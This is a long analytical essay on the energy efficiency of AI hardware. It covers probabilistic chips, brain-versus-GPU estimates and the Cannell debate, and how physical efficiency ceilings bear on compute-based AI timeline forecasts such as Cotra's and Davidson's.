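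Z1 is also limited by its short connections, the longest of which spans only about four places on the grid. When two distant values affect each other, the chip has to connect them through a chain of p-bits that all hold the same value. One of the programs in *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* reconstructs a map from a few noisy measurements. Its 336 unknown numbers have 8 bits each and would need 2,688 p-bits at one per bit, but the program takes about 14,000 on Z1's grid. Amico and colleagues ran all their examples in software, and they warn that these don't demonstrate energy efficiency on real hardware.

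### Normal Computing

Normal Computing, another start-up, also computes with random motion but tries to avoid the wait for mixing. Its first prototype, eight analog cells on a circuit board, did linear algebra. If a voltage x has the energy ½ax² − bx, it fluctuates around b/a, so its average over time gives b/a. Averaging many coupled voltages solves a system of linear equations in the same way.

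The company's first chip, CN101, is digital and takes small random steps that imitate such a system. Coles (2026), in *AI Inference Needs New Hardware*, explains that Normal's machines don't have to reach equilibrium, so a designer can fix in advance when they finish. He argues that determinism makes conventional chips do extra work to suppress the noise in their circuits, generate artificial randomness in software, and keep every part in step with a clock.

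CN101 has generated handwritten digits on one chip and CIFAR-10 images on six. The image generator runs its ten layers ten times, for a hundred in all. The chips worked on all hundred at once and finished in 62 times fewer cycles than they would have needed one layer at a time. The images differed from the exact calculation by a pixel error of about 0.06. These results show that the method works on a small scale, but Coles gives no energy figures, and fewer cycles don't necessarily mean less energy. If all hundred layers were busy throughout, the chips did more total work than they would have done running one layer at a time.

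Coles's main criticism of p-bits is that they require users to train new models to suit the hardware. He compares this to quantum computing, where engineers built devices first and then looked for uses. Normal wants to run existing models. Jelinčič and colleagues argue that today's language models suit GPUs because researchers developed them on GPUs, so judging new hardware by these models favors GPUs.

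The cost of retraining alone may not matter much, since a company that serves a model to millions of users can spread it across them. The bigger risk is that p-bit models may not match conventional ones on hard tasks, however long they train, and nobody yet knows whether they can. Normal's approach avoids that risk but probably gives up some of the savings, because the conventional models it imitates need far more precise arithmetic than adding ±1 inputs.

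### Other comparisons with GPUs

Researchers outside these two companies published several comparisons in 2026. *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (2026) has the best-measured baseline because it recorded a GPU's actual power on the same problems. The task was annealing, which gradually reduces randomness so that a network settles into a low-energy state. Annealing is useful for optimization but doesn't generate images or text. The GPU used 3.6 to 5.1 times as much energy as the million-p-bit machine. A smaller, overclocked machine used less than 2% of the GPU's energy on problems with about 50,000 p-bits.

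The GPU program could handle any sparse network. The comparison leaves out a faster program for one special kind of problem because neither the team's machine nor its own GPU program relies on that problem's special features. The paper cautions that its ratios describe these particular machines and can't show how efficient a purpose-built chip could be. According to UC Santa Barbara's project page, *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits*, project leader Kerem Çamsarı co-founded Flucta, a start-up that sells probabilistic hardware for AI inference.

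*Conditional Dynamical Systems for Image Generation* (2026) proposes a network of 4,096 two-valued elements that settles into a pattern, which a small neural network then decodes into an image. The design would use 5.9 µJ per image if the decoder ran on hardware that computes inside its memory, but millijoules, hundreds of times as much, if it ran on a GPU. Most of the GPU baselines, which ran on an NVIDIA L40S, used far more energy than either version. As with Extropic's photographs, the energy saved by the whole system depends on its conventional part.

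The gap is much wider for random numbers alone. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) measured a GPU that produced 3.5 billion 32-bit random samples per joule, or about 9 picojoules per bit. Extropic's measured circuit uses about 25,000 times less energy per bit. How much energy this saves in a program depends on how many random numbers the program needs for each ordinary calculation.

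### Language models

Coles points out that language models use randomness as well, because they draw each token from a probability distribution. But they need only one random number per token, which takes a GPU about 0.3 nJ to generate. Calculating the distribution for a model like Beam takes at least 3 mJ on Rubin, or about ten million times as much, so generating random numbers more efficiently can't noticeably reduce the model's energy use. To do that, a p-bit machine would have to take over the calculation itself, which means running a different kind of language model.

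A convincing test would compare the electricity used by a p-bit language model with that used by a current GPU running an efficient conventional model in FP4 or FP8. The p-bit model would have to predict text as well as a conventional model of known quality, and the measurement would have to cover the whole system, including any conventional chips that help. The test would be most informative at several model sizes, since mixing gets harder as models become more capable. None of the papers and company announcements described above includes such a test.

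Normal has turned toward language models. Coles writes that Normal's current reference systems run models with up to 128 billion parameters, and that a planned version would compute attention inside the memory for models with up to a trillion. He gives no speed, energy or accuracy figures for either. The design combines random analog computation with computing in memory, so its energy use would also rise with precision, which limits other analog chips.

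Extropic will soon have enough hardware to attempt a test at a modest scale. A billion p-bits with 16 neighbors each have about 8 billion connections, as many as a small language model has parameters, though each connection reaches only a short distance. In July, Extropic (2026) announced a non-binding letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce for up to $75 million. The funds would help bring the first Z1 clusters online, test the chips on generative-AI benchmarks and move production of a revised chip, Z1.5, to an American factory. Payment would depend on a final agreement and on Extropic meeting project milestones.

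## The human brain as a benchmark for efficiency

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly a hundredth of what one Rubin GPU draws. On the best-known estimate, the brain is only about four times as efficient as a data center full of Rubin chips working in FP4. People often cite the brain as proof that computers could become thousands of times more efficient, but that follows only if its activity is equivalent to a very large number of chip operations and engineers can copy whatever makes it efficient. Neither is certain.

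### How many operations the brain is worth

Neurons send brief electrical pulses, called spikes, to other neurons across junctions called synapses. A strong synapse affects the receiving neuron more than a weak one does, much as a large weight has more effect than a small one in an artificial network. The obvious comparison is therefore between one spike arriving at one synapse and one or a few FLOP.

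*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough to do everything the brain can do, given the right software. Its main method starts from the brain's 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, each of which passes on 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. If modeling a spike's effect at a synapse takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith also considered slower chemical signals and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, and doubted that they would add much.

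Carlsmith checked this range against parts of the brain that software can imitate. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated that the retina performs the equivalent of 1e9 calculations a second, which scales up to between 1e12 and 1e15 for the whole brain. Newer neural networks that predict how retinal cells fire need far more computation, and scaling up from them gives 1e16 to 1e20. Carlsmith gives these estimates less weight, partly because the retina is so specialized.

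Language models provide another check on estimates of the brain's computation. Reflection AI's Beam needs about 4.7e10 FLOP per token, so writing ten tokens a second, which is faster than people talk, takes about 5e11 FLOP/s. That is about a twentieth of the low end of Carlsmith's range, though writing is only part of what a brain does.

Carlsmith concludes that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, and that there is a less than 10% chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is needed. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argues for modestly lower numbers in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. These figures assume that memory and data movement don't limit the computer's performance.

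### The bound from Landauer's limit

Landauer's limit gives a rough upper bound on the brain's computing speed. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, erasing a bit releases at least 3.0e-21 joules of heat, so the brain's 20 watts allows at most about 7e21 erasures a second. If an 8-bit operation erases 8 bits, the bound is 9e20 FLOP/s. An efficient digital multiplier erases about 512 bits for each 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the bound to about 1e19 FLOP/s.

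The brain may not do anything like a FLOP. Carlsmith compares the problem to using the mortar in an old bridge to estimate how many bricks a new one needs, which works only if the old bridge is made of brick. In principle, the brain could also do useful computation without erasing bits, as a reversible computer does.

The better argument is that neurons waste a lot of energy. A typical spike in the cortex dissipates 1e10 to 1e11 kT. A single molecule of ATP, the brain's fuel, releases about 25 kT, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that the brain would need at least ten ATP molecules to do something as useful as one FLOP. That would put the brain below 2e19 FLOP/s. *Brain activity and cognition* reports that blowflies use about 5e-14 joules for each bit of visual information, 17 million times Landauer's limit. The physicist David Wolpert, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation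 with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), also expects the Landauer calculation to overestimate the brain's computation substantially.

Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, reached a very different answer using a model in which groups of neurons store information as long patterns of activity. They estimated that the brain performs 6.2e18 FLOP/s at 79% of the efficiency that Landauer's limit allows. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, a journal article with the same claim, gives the calculation. The model implies erasures that would take at least 2.37 watts, which is 79% of the roughly 3 watts the brain spends on computing and communication. The result therefore depends on how many bits the model assumes the brain erases, a number nobody has measured. The 79% figure is also hard to reconcile with spikes that dissipate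 billions of kT each.

### The brain against Rubin

If the brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, its efficiency is 5e13 FLOP/J. A 100-megawatt Rubin site reaches 1.4e13 FLOP/J at FP4 and 1.6e12 FLOP/J at FP16. The table shows how much the comparison depends on the estimate of the brain's computation.

| Brain's computation (FLOP/s) | FLOP/J at 20 W | Brain compared with Rubin site, FP4 | Brain compared with Rubin site, FP16 |
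|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 5e11 | 28 times less efficient | 3 times less efficient |
| 1e14 | 5e12 | 3 times less efficient | 3 times more efficient |
| 1e15 | 5e13 | 4 times more efficient | 30 times more efficient |
| 1e16 | 5e14 | 36 times more efficient | 310 times more efficient |
| 1e17 | 5e15 | 360 times more efficient | 3,100 times more efficient |

The low-precision column is probably the fairer comparison, since measurements of synapses in the hippocampus suggest a precision of about 5 bits. If the brain performs 1e17 FLOP/s, its efficiency would match Epoch AI's central estimate of the CMOS ceiling for FP4. If it performs 1e15 FLOP/s, its efficiency would be about a hundred times lower, so the brain's existence wouldn't show that chips could reach the ceiling.

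Two other adjustments roughly cancel out. Rubin's figures are for its rated speed, and accounting for typical utilization would about double the brain's advantage. But the site's power includes cooling, while the brain's 20 watts excludes the heart, lungs and skin that supply and cool it. A resting adult uses around 100 watts in all, and counting all of it would reduce the brain's efficiency fivefold.

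### Claims of a 100,000-fold gap

Much larger gaps usually come from comparing different things. Rasumov and De Schutter (2014) wrote in *ATP consumption in molecular reactions of neuronal signaling* that the brain uses a million times less energy than the fastest supercomputer. This figure is probably just the ratio of their power draws, since the fastest machine at the time used about 18 megawatts. But that machine also did about 3.4e16 high-precision operations a second, 34 times Carlsmith's estimate of 1e15 for the brain.

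Other comparisons use computers that simulate neurons. *Information Thermodynamics*, a review, contrasts the brain's 10 to 20 watts with about 400,000 watts for the supercomputer behind the Blue Brain Project, a detailed simulation of brain tissue. *AHaH Computing* scales up an IBM simulation of a cat-sized cortex and finds that a human-sized one would need over 7 gigawatts, 350 million times the brain's power. These figures measure the energy needed to imitate biology in detail, which an AI system doesn't have to do. At arithmetic, the brain is far less efficient than a chip. Someone who takes a minute to multiply two seven-digit numbers on paper uses about 1,200 joules of brain energy, while an H100 uses about 10 picojoules for the same calculation.

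The gap is more meaningful when measured by the energy used for learning. A human brain running at 20 watts uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours in 30 years, while Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours, nearly 60,000 times as much. Most of that gap probably comes from the number of operations each needs to learn, which better algorithms could reduce for AI without any change in the chips. The comparison also leaves out that a trained model can serve millions of people at once.

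### What hardware could copy

The brain's clearest hardware advantage is that it stores its weights where it uses them, as an analog array does. In a chip, fetching two 32-bit numbers from memory can take 64,000 times as much energy as adding them, according to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*.

Copying the brain's layout would take a very large amount of silicon, about 42 square meters to store 2e14 synapses at the density of IBM and Micron's flash chip (4.8 million weights per square millimeter). Each weight would sit idle nearly all the time, because a synapse handles less than one spike a second. This would be worthwhile only if electricity were much more expensive or silicon much cheaper.

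### Cannell's case that the brain is near the limit

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, claimed in 2021 that the brain is about a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. If so, computers could become much more efficient than the brain. Jacob Cannell argued in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is within roughly a factor of ten of the limit for a conventional, irreversible computer of its size.

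Cannell treats a wire as a chain of tiles about a nanometer long, each of which must use enough energy to pass a bit on reliably. This gives about 100 femtojoules per bit per millimeter at 1 volt, close to what chip wires use. At that rate, the brain's roughly one billion meters of wiring, carrying about 10 bits a second, would need about 1 watt.

Cannell then treats each synapse as an analog multiplier. An 8-bit multiplication takes about 100,000 charge carriers at 0.1 electronvolts each, so the brain's 1e14 to 1e15 synaptic operations a second need another 0.1 to 1 watt. This brings the total to 1 to 2 watts, compared with the 10 watts he gives as the brain's actual budget. He says a brain running a thousand times faster would use about 10 kilowatts, which would be very hard to cool in such a small volume.

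Frank and Edwards noticed a similar coincidence. They assume about 7e14 synapse firings a second, which means each firing uses 28.6 femtojoules, though they mark the brain figures as very rough. They suggest that the practical limit for 8-bit arithmetic is about the same, based on their view that CMOS has only a tenfold improvement left. They calculate that an H100 uses 253 femtojoules per FP8 operation, but the speed and power on their slide give 177. That speed appears to count skipped multiplications by zero. Without them, the figure is about 350, or 12 times the energy of a synapse firing. Rubin uses 100 to 130 femtojoules, about four times as much as a synapse firing. At Epoch AI's ceiling, an 8-bit operation would use less than 1 femtojoule.

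### Objections to Cannell

The wire argument is the weakest part of Cannell's case. Byrnes objected that a short wire doesn't copy a bit from tile to tile, because the whole wire rises to the new voltage together. By the ½CV² formula, charging a typical on-chip wire dissipates about 100 femtojoules per millimeter at 1 volt, so Cannell's figure looks right at that voltage. At 0.1 volts, the formula gives about 1 femtojoule per millimeter, while Cannell's tile model gives 10.

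A coaxial cable is an even clearer counterexample. A calculation quoted in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* considers 100 meters of commercial cable carrying a 1-watt signal at 5 gigahertz. The cable loses about nine tenths of the signal as heat, but the remaining signal could carry 160 billion bits a second. The loss is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimeter, far below Cannell's lower bound of 10. The cable is much too thick for a chip, but it shows that physics allows losses below that bound.

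In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, the pseudonymous commenter DaemonicSigil disputed the amount of energy Cannell says reliable computation must dissipate, arguing that the extra energy a reliable bit holds doesn't all have to become heat when the machine erases it. Cannell replied that in conventional computers all of it does become heat, and said he should have written "limits for conventional computation". Both are right about the physics, but with that qualification Cannell's limit doesn't cover reversible machines.

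The synapse estimate depends on what counts as a synaptic operation. In a comment on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, one skeptic asked how the brain could be near any limit when each spike moves thousands of molecules and ions across a synapse and the cell must then pump them back. Cannell replied that a synapse stores a weight, multiplies by it, updates it and amplifies the signal, and that an analog device needs many carriers to be precise.

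That answer works only if the synapse needs 8 bits. The minimum energy for an 8-bit analog signal at body temperature is about 3.4 femtojoules, within a factor of ten of Frank and Edwards's 28.6. For 5 bits, the minimum is about 0.05 femtojoules, more than 500 times less than the brain actually uses. Cannell chose 8 bits because artificial networks need about that much precision to learn, but acknowledged measurements nearer 5. DaemonicSigil pointed out that a digital circuit might also do the same job with less energy.

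The prize went to Byrnes, the commenters DaemonicSigil and spxtr, and Ege Erdil, who also co-wrote Epoch AI's paper on the CMOS ceiling. Each received $150, partly funded by Cannell. The organizer, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, rewarded new technical arguments and did not rule on who was right. He was initially sympathetic to Cannell, but by July 2023 he was ["much more skeptical"](#) and thought the tile model was probably invalid.

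### What this means for the cost of human-level AI

If matching a brain takes 1e15 FLOP/s, a Rubin site running at its rated speed would use about 71 watts per brain, and the electricity would cost less than a cent an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 1e17 FLOP/s, the electricity would cost about 71 cents an hour. Electricity is about a tenth of the total cost, so the total would be roughly 7 cents to $7 an hour, and several times more at realistic utilization.

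Cannell estimated from 2021 GPUs that each human-level AI would use about 1 kilowatt, falling eventually to about 10 watts. Byrnes pointed out that even for a system using a thousand times the brain's power, electricity would cost less than his local minimum wage. He wrote in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* that the dispute didn't directly matter for the risks from AI. Cannell replied that at 20 kilowatts each, all the world's power could support only about 250 million such systems.

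The disagreement matters more when power limits how many systems can run. The table shows how many systems a 100-megawatt site could support. The figures for Rubin and the CMOS ceiling assume 1e15 FLOP/s per brain.

| Assumption | Power per brain-equivalent | Number on 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin at rated speed, FP4 | 71 W | 1.4 million |
| Cannell's eventual figure | 10 W | 10 million |
| Epoch AI's CMOS ceiling, FP4, arithmetic only | 0.2 W | 470 million |
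| Yudkowsky's million-fold gap | 20 microwatts | 5 trillion |

If matching a brain takes 1e17 FLOP/s instead, the Rubin site could run only 14,000 brain equivalents. Chips at the CMOS ceiling could run about 4.7 million, still fewer than Cannell's 10 million.

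## What efficiency ceilings imply for compute-based forecasts

Gains in energy efficiency account for only about a fifth of the growth in the computing power that developers use to train frontier models. If chips stopped becoming more efficient tomorrow, forecasts for 2030 would shift by a year or so. Forecasts for the 2040s would change much more, because the faster sources of growth will probably have run out by then.

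### Cotra's biological anchors

Most compute-based forecasts compare how many operations it would take to train some very capable AI system with how many a developer could afford in a given year. The forecast date is the year when the second number overtakes the first. The second number is a product:

effective compute = money spent × FLOP per dollar × gain from better algorithms

A ceiling on energy efficiency affects the middle term, because electricity is part of the price of an operation.

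Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy was the model for later compute-based forecasts. She estimated the computation needed for training from "biological anchors", such as the number of operations a human brain performs in a lifetime. Her median date for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, was 2050.

Cotra's model has an explicit hardware ceiling. *Transformative AI and Compute* explains that FLOP per dollar in the model doubles every 2.5 years, then levels off by 2100 at 1e24 FLOP per dollar, a millionfold gain. This is half as many orders of magnitude as computing had gained over the previous 60 years, and Cotra didn't derive the ceiling from physics.

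She justified her forecast for the first 20 years in more detail. It has computation per dollar rising about 144-fold. Better transistors contribute a factor of 3, and chips designed for deep learning contribute a factor of 6. The remaining factor of 8 is economic. When designs change more slowly, chip makers can spread their research costs over more sales, buyers can use each chip for longer, and larger production runs lower the cost. Only the first two factors, which multiply to 18, require better technology, and that is well within the few-hundred-fold gain that Epoch AI's CMOS ceiling allows.

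Cotra called these hardware forecasts "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all her estimates. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar (2023) tested them by replacing several of Cotra's numbers with the median answers that superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) gave in a 2022 tournament.

| | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Years for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 |
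| Years for spending on the largest run to double | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| Chance that enough compute is affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| Chance by 2100 | 78% | 60% |
| Median date | 2050 | about 2090 |

Slower growth in spending made the biggest difference, followed by slower price declines. The comparison kept the ceiling at 1e24 FLOP per dollar, and the ceiling has little effect on either median. Cotra's 2022 update put the 2025 value at 3.8e18, and ten doublings by 2050 would raise it about a thousandfold, to more than two orders of magnitude below the ceiling. On the superforecasters' slower trend, FLOP per dollar would still be well below the ceiling in 2090.

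The inputs that assumed slower growth have also proved inaccurate. The superforecasters expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but xAI spent about $490 million on Grok 4 in 2025.

Cotra's model underestimated growth in effective compute mainly because it underestimated algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a 2025 review by John Crox, who found that Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold. Their figures for spending and FLOP per dollar were fairly close, but algorithms improved by 200% a year instead of the expected 30%. One early critic had called Cotra's model a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, would continue. But FLOP per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold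 a year since 2023, so even if it hadn't improved at all, effective compute would have grown about sevenfold a year, roughly twice as fast as either forecaster expected.

### Davidson's model and its successors

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. Davidson's best guess was that this requires 10,000 times as much effective compute, and the median time in his simulations was about three years.

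Davidson modeled the research behind the price trend that Cotra extrapolated. He estimated from past data that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research had produced about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. In his model, AI gradually takes over that research, so progress speeds up. He varied each parameter between a cautious and an aggressive value. The seven that most affected the speed of the transition include the training requirement and the returns to software research, but no limit on hardware.

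His results do use up a lot of hardware progress, though. The simulations give these median doubling times for FLOP per dollar:

| Years before full automation | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 years |
| 5 | 2.7 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years |
| 1 | 0.3 years |

Interpolating between these figures gives a gain of nearly 40-fold over the first nine years and at least another tenfold in the last year, or roughly 400-fold in total. That is more than the 130- to 310-fold gap between a Rubin chip and the CMOS ceiling. The total is only a rough guide, because the medians come from different simulation runs and chips can get cheaper without using less energy. It suggests that the ceiling could slow the last year of Davidson's transition and whatever follows, but not the earlier years.

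The newest model in this line of work is the *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Its fast scenario reaches superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by about mid-2031. If chips' energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, it will be only about 4.5 times today's level by then, so a ceiling higher than that can't affect the date. The model is far more sensitive to the time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

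METR, which measures AI capabilities, built an alternative model with 8 parameters instead of 33. In most of its simulations, AI efficiency rises between a thousandfold and ten-million-fold by 2035. Even a thousandfold increase is more than FLOP/J can gain within CMOS, so nearly all of the improvement has to come from software.

Epoch AI has also published a forecast built directly on a physical limit. *Predicting GPU Performance* assumes that transistors can't shrink below about 0.7 nanometers and that each processing core needs a minimum number of them. Fitted to 1,948 GPUs, the model predicts that progress will stop between 2027 and 2035 at 1e14 to 1e15 FLOP/s. The forecast covers FP32 speed and leaves out the specialized matrix units that do most AI arithmetic, so AI chips can keep improving after that speed levels off.

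The same page converts the limit to 1e22 to 1e23 FLOP per dollar, which looks like a mistake, because that is the total number of operations a chip running at those speeds would do over three years. If the chip cost $10,000, it would offer 1e18 to 1e19 FLOP per dollar, about what buyers already get.

### What drives the growth in training compute

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The table divides this growth among its sources. Each source's share is the logarithm of its growth factor divided by the logarithm of five, because the factors multiply.

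| Source | Growth per year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| More power | 2.2-fold | 49% |
| Longer runs | 1.4-fold | 21% |
| Energy efficiency | 1.4-fold | 21% |
| Unexplained | 1.16-fold | 9% |

The unexplained part probably arises because the estimates cover different years and models. Without efficiency gains, growth would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, unless power or training time grew faster. A thousandfold increase would then take 5.4 years instead of 4.3. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, a thousandfold increase in effective compute would take 2.9 years instead of 2.6.

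Longer training runs will stop adding to compute growth before efficiency gains do. Many of the largest runs last around 100 days, and if their length grows 1.4-fold a year, they will last a full year in about four years. In a 2024 study of the limits to scaling, Epoch AI considered runs longer than a year unlikely because developers want to restart with better methods.

The fivefold annual growth in training compute can also be split into a 3.5-fold rise in training costs and a 1.49-fold rise in FLOP per dollar. Spending can't keep rising at that rate for long. Starting from Grok 4's $490 million in 2025, the trend would reach 1% of American GDP, about $300 billion, around 2030. Cotra treated that share as the most a single project would ever spend.

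If spending then grew only as fast as the economy, at about 3% a year, training compute would grow about 1.5-fold a year, nearly all of it from cheaper hardware. A hardware ceiling would matter much more than it does now, because it would determine how long even this slower growth could last. Today, a developer can make up for slow chip progress by buying more chips.

### The electricity floor

Even a free chip needs electricity, which sets a minimum price for each operation. A dollar buys 10 kilowatt-hours at 10 cents each, or 3.6e7 joules, so

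maximum FLOP per dollar = 3.6e7 × FLOP/J

| Hardware | FLOP/J | Maximum FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin site, FP16 | 1.6e12 | 5.8e19 |
| Rubin site, FP4 | 1.4e13 | 5.0e20 |
| CMOS ceiling, FP16 | 2.9e14 | 1.0e22 |
| CMOS ceiling, FP4 | 4.7e15 | 1.7e23 |

Cotra's maximum of 1e24 is higher than every number in the last column. To reach it, a conventional chip at the efficiency ceiling would have to be free and run on electricity costing 1.7 cents per kilowatt-hour in FP4, or 0.1 cents in FP16. The true FP4 ceiling could be five times higher than the central estimate, which would nearly close the gap. Otherwise, reaching her long-run price would require something beyond conventional chips. Cotra did mention reversible and optical computing as possible sources of later gains, so her assumption is at least consistent, but the second half of her hardware curve depends on technologies that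 have not yet outperformed ordinary chips.

Electricity is only about a tenth of the cost of AI computing now, so the floor is far from binding. Electricity's share rises when chips get cheaper faster than they get more efficient. On Epoch AI's trends, computing per dollar of hardware grows 1.49-fold a year and energy efficiency grows 1.4-fold, so the ratio of electricity cost to hardware cost grows about 6% a year. At that rate, electricity would take about 35 years to reach half of the total cost. If efficiency stopped improving and chips kept getting cheaper at the same rate, it would take 5 or 6 years.

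If efficiency growth slows to about 5% a year in the mid-2030s, as the industry's device roadmap suggests, electricity would make up half of the cost around 2040. That date is probably too early, because whatever slows efficiency growth would also slow the fall in chip prices. If FLOP per dollar grows only 20% a year after the slowdown, electricity would reach half of the cost in the late 2040s.

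Beyond that point, cheaper chips could at most halve the price of an operation again. Cheaper electricity would help, but Ostrovsky shows that the average American electricity price, adjusted for inflation, stayed between about 15 and 20 cents per kilowatt-hour from 2000 to 2024.

The efficiency ceiling matters most to forecasts that require a very large amount of training compute. Davidson's median requirement was 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Six years of threefold annual gains in algorithmic efficiency cut that to about 1.4e33. On Rubin chips at FP16, such a run would use about 240,000 terawatt-hours, nearly eight times the electricity the world generates in a year. At the CMOS ceiling, it would use about 1,300 terawatt-hours, a third of annual US generation, and the electricity would cost $130 billion. Each further year of algorithmic progress at that rate would cut these figures by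 two thirds, so a few years of software gains can save as much energy as all the remaining improvement in chips.

### Power and chip supply

For the next several years, how much power and how many chips developers can get will matter more than the limits of physics. Epoch AI's 2024 study asked how large a training run each constraint would allow by 2030:

| Constraint | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
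| Power at a single site of 1 to 5 gigawatts | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power at linked American sites, 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chip production | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Training data | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Delays in communication between chips | 3e30 to 1e32 |

The trend at the time pointed to a training run of 2e29 FLOP in 2030, 5,000 times the compute used to train Meta's Llama 3.1. The study expected power demand to grow only about 200-fold, to 6 gigawatts, because better chips would cut it by a factor of 4, a switch to FP8 by a factor of 2 and longer training runs by a factor of 3. It concluded that power would probably be the first constraint on scaling, followed by chip production.

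By mid-2026, Ostrovsky expected frontier training runs to need about 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade if trends continued. The largest American power plant can generate about 7 gigawatts. This projection already includes 40% annual gains in chip efficiency over four years. Without them, the same run would need about 38 gigawatts.

In a December 2025 newsletter, Epoch AI argued that American power supply is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky's main reason is that companies willing to pay for the chips will probably also pay for the power, which costs much less. xAI brought a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days by installing gas turbines. Data centers could also draw on spare grid capacity. If they partly shut down at peak times, cutting their annual use by 0.25%, the American grid could supply another 76 gigawatts, though operators haven't yet solved the technical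 problems.

A developer also doesn't need to put all 10 gigawatts in one place. In October 2025 Epoch AI described how a training run of that size could use about a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometers, though it expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first because that is simpler.

Power capacity at AI data centers has so far grown faster than Epoch AI expected in a 2024 study, which projected about 30 gigawatts in the United States by 2030. The world had already reached about 30 by the end of 2025. On current trends, the American total could reach 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade, according to Ostrovsky. The power of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024 and is now close to a gigawatt. At that pace, it would reach 10 gigawatts around mid-2029.

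That pace may be hard to sustain. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, and the first phase of a Meta data center due in early 2028 will have 1.7 gigawatts, less than the trend implies for that date. Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centers for OpenAI, had 0.3 gigawatts running in April 2026 and aims for more than 9 by 2029. Electricity is cheap, but the 2024 study estimated that by 2030 the infrastructure to power a training run would cost about 40% as much as the GPUs, which is a large expense for a 10-gigawatt run.

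Chip production may prove the more lasting constraint. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, while training compute grows fivefold. Longer runs account for a factor of about 1.4 of the difference. The rest requires the largest run to use a share of the world's AI chips that grows about 1.4-fold a year, which can't continue forever. A developer could shift computing from other research to its final training runs, which Ostrovsky reports took less than a quarter of research computing at OpenAI and two Chinese companies. But increasing that share from a quarter to all of it would sustain the trend for only about four years. After that, training compute would have to grow at about the same rate as chip supply.

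### Forethought's long-run totals

Forethought looked much further ahead in 2025 and estimated how far effective compute could rise before it reached physical limits. The research note gives these gains in orders of magnitude:

| Source of gain | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Software | 12 |
| Chip technology | 2 within CMOS, 6 at Landauer's limit |
| Chip production on Earth | 5 |
| Chip production in space | 9 more |

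The gains of 12, 6 and 5 orders of magnitude add up to 23 on Earth, and space-based production raises the total to 32. Adding orders of magnitude means multiplying the gains, so the sum is valid if each gain is fully available regardless of the others.

Forethought bases its software estimate on the human brain. It assumes that a person's lifetime of learning takes 1e24 FLOP and that training GPT-6 would take 1e29, which would make AI training 5 orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. Better data and better algorithms than the brain's would add another 4 to 10, so the midpoint of the total is 12. But Ostrovsky puts recent frontier training at around 1e26 FLOP, which reduces the gap to 2 orders of magnitude and the midpoint to 9. The 1e24 figure corresponds to a brain that does about 1e15 FLOP/s. If the brain does 1e17, lifetime learning also takes about 1e26 FLOP, and the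 gap disappears.

Forethought's figure of 6 orders of magnitude for improvements in chip technology is too high for a conventional machine. Its limit of 3e19 FLOP/J falls to about 1.7e16 after counting the bits that ordinary logic gates erase and the extra energy that reliable switches need. That is roughly 3 orders of magnitude above the 1e13 FLOP/J that Forethought uses for today's chips. Going further would probably require a reversible, analog or probabilistic machine.

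Forethought's estimate for chip production is about right. It measures production by energy, with AI's share of electricity rising 100-fold and solar power expanding the supply 3,000-fold. Some of the 100-fold rise has already happened. AI data centers had 30 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, nearly 1% of the world's average electricity generation, compared with Forethought's starting estimate of 0.1 to 0.3%. Reaching the same final share would now take a 10- to 30-fold rise, so the total remaining gain is still about 5 orders of magnitude.

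With these changes, the total on Earth is about 17 orders of magnitude instead of 23. That is still far more than the 4 that Davidson thought would separate AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work from AI that can do all of it.

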